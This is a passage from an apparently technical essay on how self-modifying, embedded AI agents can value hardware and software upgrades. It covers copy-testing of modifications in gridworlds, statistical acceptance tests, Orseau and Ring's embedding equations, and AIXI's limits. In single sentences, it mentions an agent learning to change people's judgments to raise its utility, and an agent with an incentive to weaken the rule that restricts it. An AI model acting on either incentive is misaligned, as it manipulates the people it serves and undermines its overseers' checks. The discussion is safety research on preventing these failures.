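But the earlier model may contain an error that the upgrade corrects. Suppose a robot takes a green light to mean that it has delivered a parcel. With more memory, it learns a better model and discovers that the light means the delivery slot is jammed. It clears the slot, the light goes out, and it starts delivering parcels. Under the old model, each of these deliveries counts as a failure because the light is off, so the memory upgrade that made them possible gets a low value. The robot scores later actions with the better model, but the installation keeps its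 low score, so the robot may refuse the next memory board.

In his email, Hibbard claimed a further advantage for learning values from the past. An agent's design may require its utility function to change as its model improves. If the agent plans with its current utility function, it may want to remove this requirement, because the changed function could lead it to act against the current one. The self-modeling agent learns from values that already reflect such changes, so its choices, Hibbard argued, need not conflict with its design.

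If people's judgments determine the utility, however, the agent may learn that changing the people gets it higher values. To prevent this, Hibbard gives a value of 0 to past actions that made people rate the same outcomes more highly than before. The agent must still recognize new actions of the same kind, and Hibbard admits that this depends on how accurately the model generalizes from past to future. He finds it hard to imagine a proof that the model will generalize accurately, and suggests estimating the probability instead. An agent considering its first upgrade of a new kind depends on the same sort of generalization, but has no earlier case from which to estimate how far to trust it.

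## Can an agent test an upgrade on a copy of itself first?

An agent with no record of how an upgrade performs can create one by giving the upgrade to a copy of itself and watching how the copy does. The agent doesn't have to work out what it would conclude with a better machine, because the copy does that reasoning and the agent needs only the copy's score. Miles disliked encoding cameras and hammers as hidden state, so he proposed a different formalism and tested this idea in it.

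### Agents that the environment can change

Miles calls his formalism a Markov decision process with embedded agents. Each agent is a triple of a brain, a set of actions and a set of sensors. A sensor turns the state of the environment, the rewards and the list of agents into a perception. The brain takes the agent's reward, perceptions and available actions, and returns an action and an updated brain. The main difference from an ordinary decision process is in the transition function:

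T(state, agents, actions) = (next state, next agents)

Because T returns a new list of agents, it can add a sensor, remove an action, rewrite a brain, or create and delete whole agents. When a robot picks up a hammer, T adds "swing" to the robot's actions.

One time step has four stages:

1. Every agent's sensors read the current state, rewards and agents.
2. Every brain chooses an action and updates itself.
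3. The reward function gives each agent a reward.
4. The transition function produces the next state and the next list of agents.

So an agent changes its own brain by learning, and then the environment may change the agent again.

The agents are still separate from the state, in a list of their own. The reward function is given from outside, so no agent can travel to the source of its reward and tamper with it. Sensors, actions and brains are indivisible, so if a rock cracks a camera, T has to replace the old sensor with a worse one, which the brain treats as an unfamiliar device.

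The formalism also sets no limit on how much a brain can compute in one step, so a faster processor that runs the same program makes no difference, just as in the standard framework. To represent a faster processor, the modeller has to replace the brain with another that chooses better actions. Miles suggests adding a resource limit in future work.

### The copying procedure

Miles's algorithm, "just-copy-it", is a brain built around Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimated values, one for each pair of perception and action. The agent uses Q-learning to choose among the actions that won't modify it. When it notices an action that leads to an untested modification, it creates a copy of itself that takes the modification. The copy can't make further copies and avoids all other modifications.

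The agent then waits 1,000 steps, recording the copy's rewards, and deletes the copy. If the copy's average reward was higher than the agent's own average before the trial, the agent adopts the modification. Otherwise it avoids that modification from then on.

An agent that receives a reward of 0.10 per step gives up 100 units of reward during the 1,000-step trial. If the upgrade raises its reward to 0.12 per step, it needs another 5,000 steps to make up the loss. Discounting makes the trial much harder to justify. Miles's environments have a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the weight of a reward 1,000 steps away to about 0.00004. By the value recursion, the trial would be worthwhile only if the upgrade multiplied the agent's reward by more than 23,000. The agent runs the trial because Miles programmed it to, without comparing the value of testing with the value of carrying on.

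### Whisky, coffee and soap

The main test comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small environments for testing whether learning agents behave safely. In the original version, an agent crosses a grid to reach a gold coin worth 50. On the way it can drink whisky, which is worth 5 but raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it takes random actions most of the time. Q-learning doesn't learn to avoid the whisky, because it estimates the value of the best policy the agent could follow, and the best policy after drinking is still to walk straight to the gold. Sarsa, a related method, estimates the value of what the agent actually does, including its random actions, and learns to walk around the whisky.

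Miles made the effect of the whisky permanent. His agents lived on a 10 × 10 grid with up to ten walls, received a reward of 1 each time they reached the goal, and then returned to the start. Over runs of about 20,000 steps, the ordinary Q-learning agent drank the whisky and did badly. The copying agent received almost no reward at first because it stood still to watch its copy, but it avoided the whisky in all but one run.

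Miles then added coffee, which sets the exploration rate back to 0.05. Ordinary Q-learning could now recover by itself, and it learned to drink the coffee and avoid the whisky because the whisky had left its table intact. It again did badly with soap, which erases the table, because an agent that forgets everything when it touches the soap can't learn to avoid it. The copying agent learned to avoid the soap permanently because the soap erased only its copy's memory.

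The copying agent has an advantage in this comparison because its sensors warn it when a neighboring square will modify it. An agent with the same warning could have avoided the whisky and the soap by refusing every modification. Miles's second test includes a cautious agent that does this.

In that test, agents sort the files on a computer while a simulated user keeps adding, changing and deleting them. The reward for sorting a file is the number of lines corrected minus a tenth of the number of swaps. For a file with 20 lines out of place, a bubble sort that needs 95 swaps earns 10.5, and a quicksort that needs 30 swaps earns 17. Three of the files are programs that modify any agent that runs them. One adds quicksort to the agent's actions, one removes all its sorting actions, and one erases its table.

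Miles compared three agents over 500,000 steps:

- A Q-learning agent that couldn't run programs did reasonably well with bubble sort.
- A Q-learning agent that could run programs lost its ability to sort and ended up earning nothing.
- The copying agent ran the program that added quicksort and avoided the other two.

Here the copying agent made a gain it would have missed by refusing every modification. But quicksort is better in this test only because it needs fewer swaps. Both methods sort a file in a single step, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of faster computing.

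### The refused camera

In other gridworld runs, the copying agent accepted a lower exploration rate, longer legs that moved it two squares at a time, and a camera that let it see farther. But it consistently refused another camera, which showed everything within a radius of several squares. Miles explains that this camera made the Q-learning table too large for the copy to learn during the trial.

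An ideal agent would have no reason to refuse a camera that adds to its old view, since by Blackwell's theorem the combined view is at least as useful as the old one alone. But a learner that stores a separate value for each action in each view needs more time to learn when the camera gives it more views to tell apart. Suppose the new camera makes all 100 squares look different. With five actions, the table has 500 entries, so a trial of 1,000 steps allows an average of two tries for each. With the old sensors, many squares look alike, and what the agent learns on one also applies to the others.

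*Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Many Sensors and Actuators* (Porta and Celaya, 2011) describes how each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of situations a learner may have to explore. The learner can therefore perform worse with better information, even if a new feature predicts reward better than any of the old ones. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) shows that when a learner visits all its table entries about equally often, the experience it needs grows in proportion to the number of entries.

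Whether a more detailed view helps an agent depends on how much experience it will have. In *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017) separate the error that would remain with unlimited data from the error caused by having too little. More detail tends to reduce the first and increase the second. They tested learners on 50 randomly generated POMDPs, giving them either the latest observation alone or the last two or three. Using only the latest observation worked best with little data, but the longer histories worked better once there was more.

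The camera could have followed the same pattern. Suppose a robot earns 0.10 per step with its old sensors. With the camera, it earns 0.05 per step for the first 2,000 steps, while learning, and 0.15 after that. In a trial of 1,000 steps, the camera averages 0.05, so the robot refuses it. Over 20,000 steps, the robot would have earned 2,800 with the camera and 2,000 with the old sensors. The camera's average overtakes the old one only after 4,000 steps, so refusing is correct only if the robot will stop working by then.

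Miles suggests replacing the fixed trial period with a rule that the agent keeps watching the copy until it is confident enough. The agent might still reject the camera, because it could become very confident that the copy was doing worse while the copy was still learning. The agent would do better to check whether the copy's reward was still rising.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider a learner that separates two kinds of points with a polynomial and can keep raising its degree. Each increase fits the existing data at least as well as before, so a learner that judges by fit may never stop. They prove that a learner is still guaranteed in general to learn from a limited sample only if there is a fixed bound on the complexity of everything its modifications could lead it to use. Their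 safeguard accepts a change only if it reduces the error on separate data by a set margin and stays under a complexity cap that can rise with the amount of data. The proof assumes that every example comes independently from the same source, which isn't true of a robot whose actions affect what it sees next. But the result explains why a trial with new rewards is a better test than a comparison with old records.

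### A harmful change adopted by chance

In the one run where the copying agent drank the whisky, its copy had by chance earned a higher average reward after drinking. Such accidents are likely when rewards are rare. Suppose a sober agent reaches the goal an average of 6 times in 1,000 steps and a drunk one 3 times. If the arrivals are random and independent, the drunk copy will beat the sober agent's score in about 12% of trials. An agent that tested ten modifications this harmful would have about a 70% chance of adopting at least one. If the agent and its copy each take 10,000 steps, the chance of a mistake in each trial falls below one in a thousand.

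Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a way to limit mistakes over a whole series of trials. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. The agent starts with a total error allowance δ and spends part of it on each trial. For example, trial k can use

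αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

These amounts never add up to more than δ, so if each test is valid at its own level, the chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement is at most δ, however many changes the agent tries. With δ = 0.05, the first trial may use 0.025 and the tenth about 0.00045.

The stricter tests need longer trials. Suppose the agent compares the old and new versions on n independent tasks, with each difference in score between −1 and 1. If the true average improvement is μ, the agent will detect it with probability at least 1 − β when

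n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

To detect an improvement of 0.1 with 90% probability, the agent needs about 2,400 comparisons in the first trial and about 3,700 in the tenth. Detecting an improvement of 0.01 takes a hundred times as many.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on settings for a numerical integration program, in 2,000 simulated runs with 40 proposed changes each. When the program adopted any change that looked good on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. With the error allowance, no runs did, but the tests needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test of each change also made no mistakes and needed slightly fewer comparisons. In other simulations, the allowance prevented more errors than the ordinary test, but nearly all of those errors were adoptions of changes with no effect, and the allowance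 missed more real improvements. The results are good evidence for longer trials but weaker evidence for a shared allowance.

### When the copy is a poor guide

Miles's method also requires the agent to copy itself, which is easier in a gridworld than in a warehouse. In the gridworld, the transition function simply creates the copy. A real robot can copy its program to another computer, but it needs a second body to test a new arm. It also has to obtain the arm before the trial, so if most of the expense is in obtaining it, the trial can't save much.

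The agent must know that a modification is coming and recognize whether it has tested that modification before. Miles says that an agent without such a warning could treat every kind of square it hasn't explored as a possible hazard. This precaution would not help a robot that accidentally drops its memory board.

The trial conditions must also resemble those the agent will face later. Miles's agent compares the copy's rewards with its own earlier rewards, so a move to an easier warehouse could again make a useless upgrade look good. The agent could avoid this by working alongside the copy and comparing their rewards over the same period. But *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that the upgrade may change the conditions. A faster robot may do very well while there is a backlog of parcels, then clear the backlog and have little use for its speed. The paper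 adjusts its test for such changes and rejects doubtful upgrades, but doesn't prove that the combined method is safe.

An upgrade may also matter mainly because of the further upgrades it makes possible. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) describes two recent systems that treat this differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine judges new versions of an agent by their benchmark scores, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which versions to build on by the success of their descendants. Miles's copy avoids all further modifications, so his trial can't detect this kind of benefit.

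Finally, testing the modification on the copy must not harm the original. Miles imagines a soap, which he calls a "bath bomb", that also erases the memories of other agents, so the copying agent would lose its own memory during the trial. The testing procedure needs similar protection. Wu and colleagues put the test and its data beyond the reach of any proposed change, and Wang and colleagues warn that an agent may have an incentive to weaken the rule that restricts it. If the agent can also upgrade the rule, it needs another rule to judge that upgrade.

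### Small errors that grow

Even an agent that makes only small errors in judging modifications can end up much worse off. Tětek and colleagues study an agent whose first choice, including its choice of future policies, is worth at most ε less than the best available. They prove that after t − 1 steps of possible self-modification, the expected loss of future value is at most

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)).

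The reason is that a loss of δ at step t is discounted to γ^(t−1) · δ at the first step, so the agent may accept any later loss whose discounted value is less than ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.1 after 22 steps and 1 after 44. After 66 steps it reaches 10, the most value an agent can have when its utility is at most 1 per step.

For example, suppose a robot can install a memory board that works perfectly for 66 steps and then fails, leaving the robot unable to earn anything. Discounted to the start, the loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10 = 0.0096, which is within the permitted error of 0.01, so the robot may install the board. Tětek and colleagues note that the loss doesn't matter to someone who really values the future so little, but it matters a great deal if the designer added the discount factor only to make planning easier.

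This growth comes from imperfect choices rather than imperfect knowledge. With the same discount factor, an agent that always makes the choice it considers best loses at most 0.2 if its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step. If its environment model is wrong by up to 0.01 in total probability at each step, it loses at most 1.65. Neither limit rises with time, because such an agent never switches to a policy it considers worse.

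These worst-case limits depend on strong assumptions. The agent can change its policy in any way at any step, without using resources or directly affecting the environment. Its environment model and utility function don't account for the changes. It discounts at a constant rate over an unlimited future, and nobody steps in to correct it. Miles's agent meets few of these conditions, since it has to walk to its modifications and test them.

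A trial would protect the agent from the faulty board, because the copy would fail after 66 steps and earn nothing for the remaining 934. But a board that failed after 2,000 steps would pass the trial. Miles gives the example of a bomb that takes a million steps to go off. He suggests that the agent could store a sleeping copy of itself before each modification and wake it if its reward fell too far. But he adds that a modification could disable this safeguard, such as by making the agent do nothing but wait.

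## What changes if the environment runs the agent?

In Miles's formalism, the environment can rewrite an agent's brain, but the brain still runs outside the environment and can do any amount of computation in one step. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) starts with an agent that runs on a fixed machine and moves it into the environment in stages, until the environment does all of the agent's computing.

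### The best program for a fixed machine

Their starting point is bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian define in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment, but a real machine usually can't compute that action in time. A chess program that searched every possible game to the end would find the right move and lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program instead of the best action:

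l* = the program l that maximizes V(l, M, E), among all programs that machine M can run

As before, V(l, M, E) is the value of running program l on machine M in environment E. At each time step, M runs the program a little further and produces an action, which may be to do nothing if the program hasn't reached a decision.

In one of their examples, an agent has three procedures for making a decision. The quick one takes 2 seconds and its decisions are worth 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment in the first 10 seconds, and an agent with no decision by then gets nothing. We can use the example to put a value on 2M, a machine that runs everything twice as fast:

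| Procedure | Value on M | Value on 2M |
|---|---|---|
| quick | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| medium | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| slow | 0.21 | 0.455 |

Running several procedures in a row does no better than the best figure in each column. A designer therefore gains 0.205 from the faster machine if they also switch from the medium procedure to the slow one, but only 0.125 if they keep the medium one.

A designer can make this comparison before building the robot, but M is fixed, so the robot cannot later change it to 2M.

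### Rewriting the program within fixed limits

Orseau and Ring next let the program replace itself. At each step, the policy π reads the latest observation o, then produces an action a and the policy π′ that will act next. It has T computing steps in which to do this, and its code and working memory must fit into L bits. Its value is

V(π, h) = Σ π(a, π′ | o) · Σ ρ(o′ | ha) · [γₜ · u(hao′) + V(π′, hao′)]

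with the outer sum over all pairs (a, π′) and the inner sum over all observations o′. In words, the equation averages over what the policy may do and what it may then observe. For each case, it adds the next utility, with a weight γₜ for that time step, to the value of the policy that takes over. The best agent is the initial policy with the highest value.

Hibbard's ideal agent also chose a pair (a, π′), but it had no reason to change its policy. This agent has to change its policy even to remember something, because the policy reads only the latest observation. The agent must write anything it needs to keep into the next policy. It can also make itself more efficient. If T is 1,000 and the robot shortens a sorting routine from 900 steps to 400, it gains 500 steps for planning. But no rewrite can give it more than 1,000 steps, because T and L are constants.

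The Gödel machine has a similar design. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes its whole state, including its program and memory, by a string s that changes according to a fixed rule:

s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1))

Here Env is the state of the environment, and F represents the hardware. One part of the initial program deals with the environment, and another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms about the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the utility function, which takes computing time into account. The machine rewrites itself only if it proves that switching to a particular new program has higher expected utility than continuing with the current one.

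Carrying on includes searching for better rewrites, so the proof also shows that the machine shouldn't wait for one. The machine doesn't need to know the exact value of either option. For example, Schmidhuber says it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief effort of making the change. This avoids some of the parcel robot's difficulty in valuing a faster processor, but the machine has to pass up every improvement whose benefit it can't prove with the time and memory it has.

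### Moving the code and memory into the environment

So far, only the agent can change its program. In the next stage, which Orseau and Ring call space embedding, the environment contains the agent's code and memory and can alter both. The agent proposes its next policy π′, and the environment returns π″, the policy that will actually act:

V(π, h) = Σ π(a, π′ | o) · Σ ρ(o′, π″ | haπ′) · [γₜ · u(h⁺) + V(π″, h⁺)]

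Here h⁺ is the history h extended by the agent's output and the environment's response. The equation has the same form as before, but the value now depends on the policy the agent ends up with instead of the one it proposed.

Suppose a robot looks for a parcel with its camera and writes "left door" into its memory. The memory board has a 10% chance of slipping, which would lose the note. The robot finds the parcel 80% of the time with the note and 50% of the time without it, so before discounting its position is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. The standard recursion would give 0.8 because it assumes the agent always retains its history.

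The environment can also improve the agent. Orseau and Ring mention people who give it new sensors or more efficient code. But an environment that can read the agent's code can also treat that agent worse than others. They point out that for any reward-seeking agent, some environment gives that agent a reward of 0 at every step and every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

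At this stage, Orseau and Ring assume that an infinitely powerful computer outside the environment runs the agent's code and returns the result instantly, so a faster processor would still add no value.

### Letting the environment compute the agent

In the last stage, space-time embedding, the outside computer disappears and the environment runs the code. The constant T disappears as well, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. Orseau and Ring also drop the separate actions and observations. The agent and the environment share the agent's memory, so the environment can write information straight into it. Only a sequence of agent states remains, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on:

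V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], with the sum over all possible states πₜ

The equation averages over everything the environment may turn the agent into next. For each possibility, it adds the weighted utility at that step to the value of what follows. ρ is the probability of the agent's next state rather than of an observation. The best agent is the initial state π₁ of at most L bits with the highest V(π₁). The limit applies only to the initial state, so the agent may grow later.

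At this stage, the processor is part of the environment, as the camera was in the two rooms, so the agent's actions can change it. Orseau and Ring count this among the model's advantages, since the agent could improve the device that computes it.

We can check this with the earlier robot that could halve its computing time by spending one tick fitting a new processor. Program A, which starts on the problem at once, is again worth 0.66, and program B, which fits the processor first, is worth 0.73, so B is the better initial program. B can't have this advantage under the earlier equations, because in them nothing the agent does can speed up its computing.

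In bounded optimality, the program is interpreted by a fixed machine M, but a robot can replace its processor. In Orseau and Ring's final equation, the fixed interpreter is instead the environment's law ρ, meaning the laws of nature, which the robot can't replace and which interpret everything, including the processor.

### An agent with a heart

Orseau and Ring illustrate the final equation with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. In the best-known example, the Game of Life, each cell is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbors. The agent starts as a square of cells, and a particular pattern inside it is its "heart". The utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives and 0 once it is gone. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart.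 The best agent is the initial square whose heart survives for the largest expected number of steps.

A square of 10 × 10 cells has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible patterns, and the equation assigns a value to each. A larger square might contain circuits that detect and deflect gliders, or that build more circuits in the neighboring cells. Building more circuits would be an upgrade, and its value would be the extra time it gives the heart. The rule of the grid limits upgrades. Each cell updates once per tick, and no signal travels faster than one cell per tick, so the agent can add circuits or arrange them better but can't make the cells run faster.

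Nothing in the square has to represent the utility function. A pattern may protect its heart without calculating anything about survival, because its designer chose it well. So a high V(π₁) doesn't mean that the agent can evaluate an upgrade.

The agent may also drift away from its original cells. Orseau and Ring allow πₜ to cover the whole grid after the first step, so the utility could be the number of live cells anywhere. They accept that the boundary between agent and environment may quickly blur or disappear, although an embedded automaton can in some cases still be a standard agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) doesn't require a grid. It allows any environment that can run every algorithm, and the environment simulates the agent through its own changes of state.

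### What AIXI can't represent

Orseau and Ring claim that their embedded agents can predict that people will give them new sensors or more efficient code, but that AIXI, its time-bounded version AIXItl and the Gödel machine can't, even in principle. They add that these three agents, as currently defined, can neither predict nor control changes to the devices that compute them.

The claim is too strong for sensors. AIXI considers every computable environment, including those in which richer observations begin after someone installs a camera. If the observation set O includes the new signals, AIXI can predict them, learn what leads to them and act to bring them about. It could also observe a computer across the room and predict that a technician will replace that computer's processor tomorrow.

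AIXI can't represent a processor's effect on its own choices. Each of its hypotheses gives the probabilities of observations given the actions. In the parcel case, a slow processor makes the robot open a door at once, and a fast one makes it look first. But if the robot looks and then opens the indicated door, it finds the parcel 80% of the time with either processor. The fast processor helps only by changing which actions the robot takes, and AIXI's hypotheses don't predict its actions. AIXI assumes that it will find the best action at every later step. For the same reason, it can predict that an accident will blank its camera or disable its wheels, but not that the accident will make it choose badly.

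AIXItl has the same gap, since its limits on time and program length are constants. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the usual theorems about AIXI's performance do not apply to a world that contains AIXI, because they assume that the true environment is among AIXI's hypotheses.

It is harder to prove that AIXI must fail as an embedded agent. Wyeth and Hutter took up the question because Wyeth could find no solid formal proof. They studied joint AIXI, a variant that predicts its actions and observations together, so its hypotheses cover its own choices. They proved that it can fail to learn even an environment that just returns the agent's latest action as its reward. But the proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 makes it able to learn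 any deterministic environment.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which considers a larger class of environments with access to a special oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so a world that contains the agent can be among its hypotheses. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it has no use for a faster processor, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

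### Can a Gödel machine improve its hardware?

Schmidhuber saw no reason why a Gödel machine shouldn't add to its own hardware. He imagined one that will run for 100 years and finds a proof that it should spend 10 of them building faster computers from materials in its environment. A machine that receives no reward during those 10 years still ends up with more in total if the new hardware raises its rate of reward by more than a ninth, because 90 years at the higher rate then yield more than 100 at the old one.

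Orseau and Ring are right about the Gödel machine's original processor, but not about every computer the machine might use. The new computer is part of the environment, which the machine also has axioms about. The machine can send problems to the new computer, read the answers, or start a copy of its own program there, while its original processor still follows the rule F. If somebody replaced that processor with a faster one, the hardware axioms would be false, and proofs that used them would no longer be reliable.

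The gap may also be easier to close than their claim suggests. F already takes the state of the environment as an input, so a designer could write a rule under which the machine runs two operations per cycle while a fast board is in its slot and one otherwise. F would stay fixed, and the machine could look for a proof that it should install the board. The same method made the camera an ordinary part of the hidden state.

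Orseau and Ring mention a narrower remedy in a footnote, which they call a restricted form of external modification. Designers could set up a special protocol through which outsiders propose new code to the Gödel machine, possibly with a proof that the code has a better expected value. If the machine can verify the proof, it may adopt the code. The machine can reject a proposal, whereas a space-embedded agent cannot stop the environment from overwriting its program.

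### The price of the final equation

Space-time embedding can describe any upgrade, but it is harder to use than the standard framework. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that hiding the exchange of actions and observations makes it harder to reason about what an agent does, and that for narrow AI their framework might be a step backward from Russell's. An engineer who wants to know whether a robot should fetch a parcel before installing a processor must first work out which changes in πₜ count as fetching the parcel.

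The final equation also has no maximum over actions. Once the environment is running, everything the agent does follows from the environment's computation on the agent's bits. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes the initial program makes a real choice, and they add that the programmers are part of the environment too. The programmers can therefore use V to judge that program B is better than program A, but V doesn't give a running robot a way to decide whether to fit the processor.

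Orseau and Ring see an advantage in this. An embedded agent that calculates the consequences of its actions must also consider the consequences of calculating, which leads to self-reference. Their framework avoids the problem by giving every possible program a value and selecting the best one, and that program will deal with self-reference as far as is useful. But a limited agent still needs a way to estimate what more computing power would bring, and the framework doesn't describe one.

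Hibbard calls the framework elegant but objects that it provides no way to calculate ρ. When we compared programs A and B, we could work out 0.66 and 0.73 only because we already knew how long the processor took to fit and how much time it saved. Hibbard's self-modeling agent tries to learn such numbers from its own history. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", where ρ is the universe we live in.

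Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, specifies ρ using the kind of prior that AIXI uses. He describes an agent's life as a sequence of mind-states and supposes that a universal computer produces the sequence by running a random program. Updating on the agent's present mind-state with Bayes' rule eliminates sequences that don't contain it. Since the agent doesn't know how far along the sequence it is, Leuenberger also gives each position a prior probability.

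This answers Hibbard's objection in principle, because every mind-state now has a definite expected value. Orseau and Ring had suggested something similar, a universal prior adjusted to reflect what people know about the world. But nobody can compute the prior exactly, and Leuenberger thinks finding efficient approximations would require a new direction of research. A designer deciding whether to fit a processor would still do better to test one.

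Wyeth and Hutter have a more general doubt about the framework. It seems to them to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but it makes so few assumptions that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. For example, a rock also has a sequence of states that the environment computes, and it will score well if the utility function rewards staying in one piece. The final equation shows that a processor upgrade can have a well-defined value, but it gives little indication of which agents would recognize that value.

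### Does software have any performance of its own?

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that the problem starts earlier, with the idea that software can be intelligent. Let f₁ be the software, f₂ the interpreter that runs it and f₃ the reality in which it pursues its goals. The result is f₃(f₂(f₁)), which depends on how f₂ interprets f₁. Bennett concludes that a claim about the performance of f₁ alone is subjective. He calls the usual view "computational dualism" because it replaces Descartes' mind and matter with software and hardware.

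Bennett's main example is AIXI's preference for shorter programs. A program's length depends on the reference machine, the universal computer it is written for. Bennett cites a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that AIXI is the most intelligent agent on a standard measure if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. The guarantee fails if they use different machines.

Bennett concedes that the choice of reference machine matters much less for pure prediction. When the task is to predict a fixed sequence of bits, switching machines changes the number of errors only by a constant. If a 100-bit program can translate from one machine's language to the other's, the weight of a hypothesis may change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, but enough data will outweigh that. An agent that acts may never collect the data. If its prior makes it almost certain that a button leads to disaster, it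 won't press the button, so it won't find out that the button is harmless.

This is a serious problem for AIXI, but it concerns the agent's prior more than its hardware. The reference machine is a standard for measuring the length of hypotheses, and it need not be the robot's processor. Giving the robot a processor that runs the same code twice as fast doesn't change the hypotheses' lengths or weights. The processor matters because it determines when the answer arrives, and bounded optimality already accounts for that. "The medium procedure is worth 0.25" is incomplete, as Bennett's argument implies, but it becomes an objective claim once we specify the machine and the deadline.

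Specifying the machine is no longer enough if the robot can replace it. Bennett proposes rearranging the functions as f₂(f₃(f₁)), so that the laws of nature interpret an environment that contains the mind. Orseau and Ring do something similar. In Bennett's formalism, a body corresponds to a "vocabulary", a limited set of facts about the environment that it can express. An upgrade can therefore be a change of vocabulary, and the same task takes a different form in each vocabulary. The best vocabulary for a task is the one that most helps the agent generalize from examples.

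Bennett acknowledges that finding this vocabulary would require searching an infinite space. His measure also depends on how few examples an agent needs, not how fast it answers, so an agent whose new processor let it reach the same conclusions from the same examples in half the time might score no higher than before.

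## When can a line still be drawn between agent and environment?

Even if the laws of nature govern the agent and everything else, an observer may be able to mark off one part of the world and treat it as an agent in the standard sense. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give a condition under which this works in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They study agents that must keep learning because the world is always bigger than they are, but we can also use their condition to determine which upgrades preserve the boundary between agent and environment.

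### An automaton in the Game of Life

Lewandowski and colleagues consider worlds of cells that can together run any computation. Every cell in such a world follows the same rule, based only on nearby cells. One example is the Game of Life, which Orseau and Ring used for their agent with a heart. No signal there travels faster than one cell per tick, so a cell's state two ticks from now depends on the 5 × 5 block around it.

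An agent in such a world is an automaton with an input region X, an output region Y and an interior Θ. If these regions contain x, y and θ, then

θ′ = u(x, θ)

y = π(x, θ)

The interior's next contents θ′ and the output y therefore depend only on the input x and the interior's current contents θ. In the agent-environment framework, x is an observation, y is an action and θ is the agent's memory.

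Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory acting on a POMDP if, for some number of ticks k, the cells outside Θ that can affect Θ within k ticks are exactly those in X. Each step of the policy then lasts k ticks.

For a 10 × 10 square of cells in the Game of Life, X must be the ring of 44 cells around it if k is 1. If k is 2, the ring is two cells deep and contains 96 cells, and if k is 5, it is five cells deep and contains 300. An agent with longer steps has to treat more of its surroundings as input, because more cells can affect it before the step ends.

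Every finite region in such a world has a boundary of this kind, since the designer can always count the whole ring as input. A square of empty cells therefore meets the condition, just as a robot does. We can use the condition to find where a boundary can go, but we need some other reason to call the region inside it an agent.

The condition also covers only influences that enter the interior. A processor that heats the room affects the environment without going through Y. The proof allows for this by using the whole grid, including the agent's own cells, as the POMDP's hidden state. But the present state of the whole grid determines its next state, so there is no action left to choose. To separate the environment from the agent, the designer must also make sure that Y includes every route out of the interior.

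Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that the size of the interior limits what the automaton can do. An interior of n two-valued cells has 2ⁿ configurations. If the input never changes, the automaton must return to an earlier configuration within 2ⁿ steps and then repeat itself. With two cells, it can't signal once every five steps, because it has only four configurations. Rearranging the same cells may make better use of the available configurations, but an upgrade can raise their number only by bringing more cells inside the boundary.

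### Fitting a memory board on a small grid

Lewandowski and colleagues don't apply their condition to upgrades, but a small example shows what happens when we do. A robot is made of cells in a grid, which touch diagonally as well as side by side, as in the Game of Life. Its camera, in the first cell of a row, shows "left" or "right" at every tick and correctly identifies the parcel's door 80% of the time. The second cell is a memory cell, which copies the cell to its left. The third and fourth cells are empty. Below the third is a decision cell, which takes the majority value of the memory cells it touches, and below that is a motor that opens the chosen door. With one memory cell, the robot chooses the correct door 80% of the time.

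A gripper now carries a board with three memory cells along the row above and drops it into the second, third and fourth cells of the row. After three ticks the board holds the last three readings. If the camera's errors are independent, their majority is correct with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

We can draw the boundary in several places. The small interior contains the second cell and the decision cell. The large interior also contains the third and fourth cells. The input can be the camera alone or, for the large interior, all 14 cells that surround it. The table shows when the input and the interior are enough to determine the interior's next contents:

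| | Small interior, camera as input | Large interior, camera as input | Large interior, all 14 cells as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gripper arrives | yes | yes | yes |
| While it drops the board | no | no | yes |
| With the board in place | no | yes | yes |

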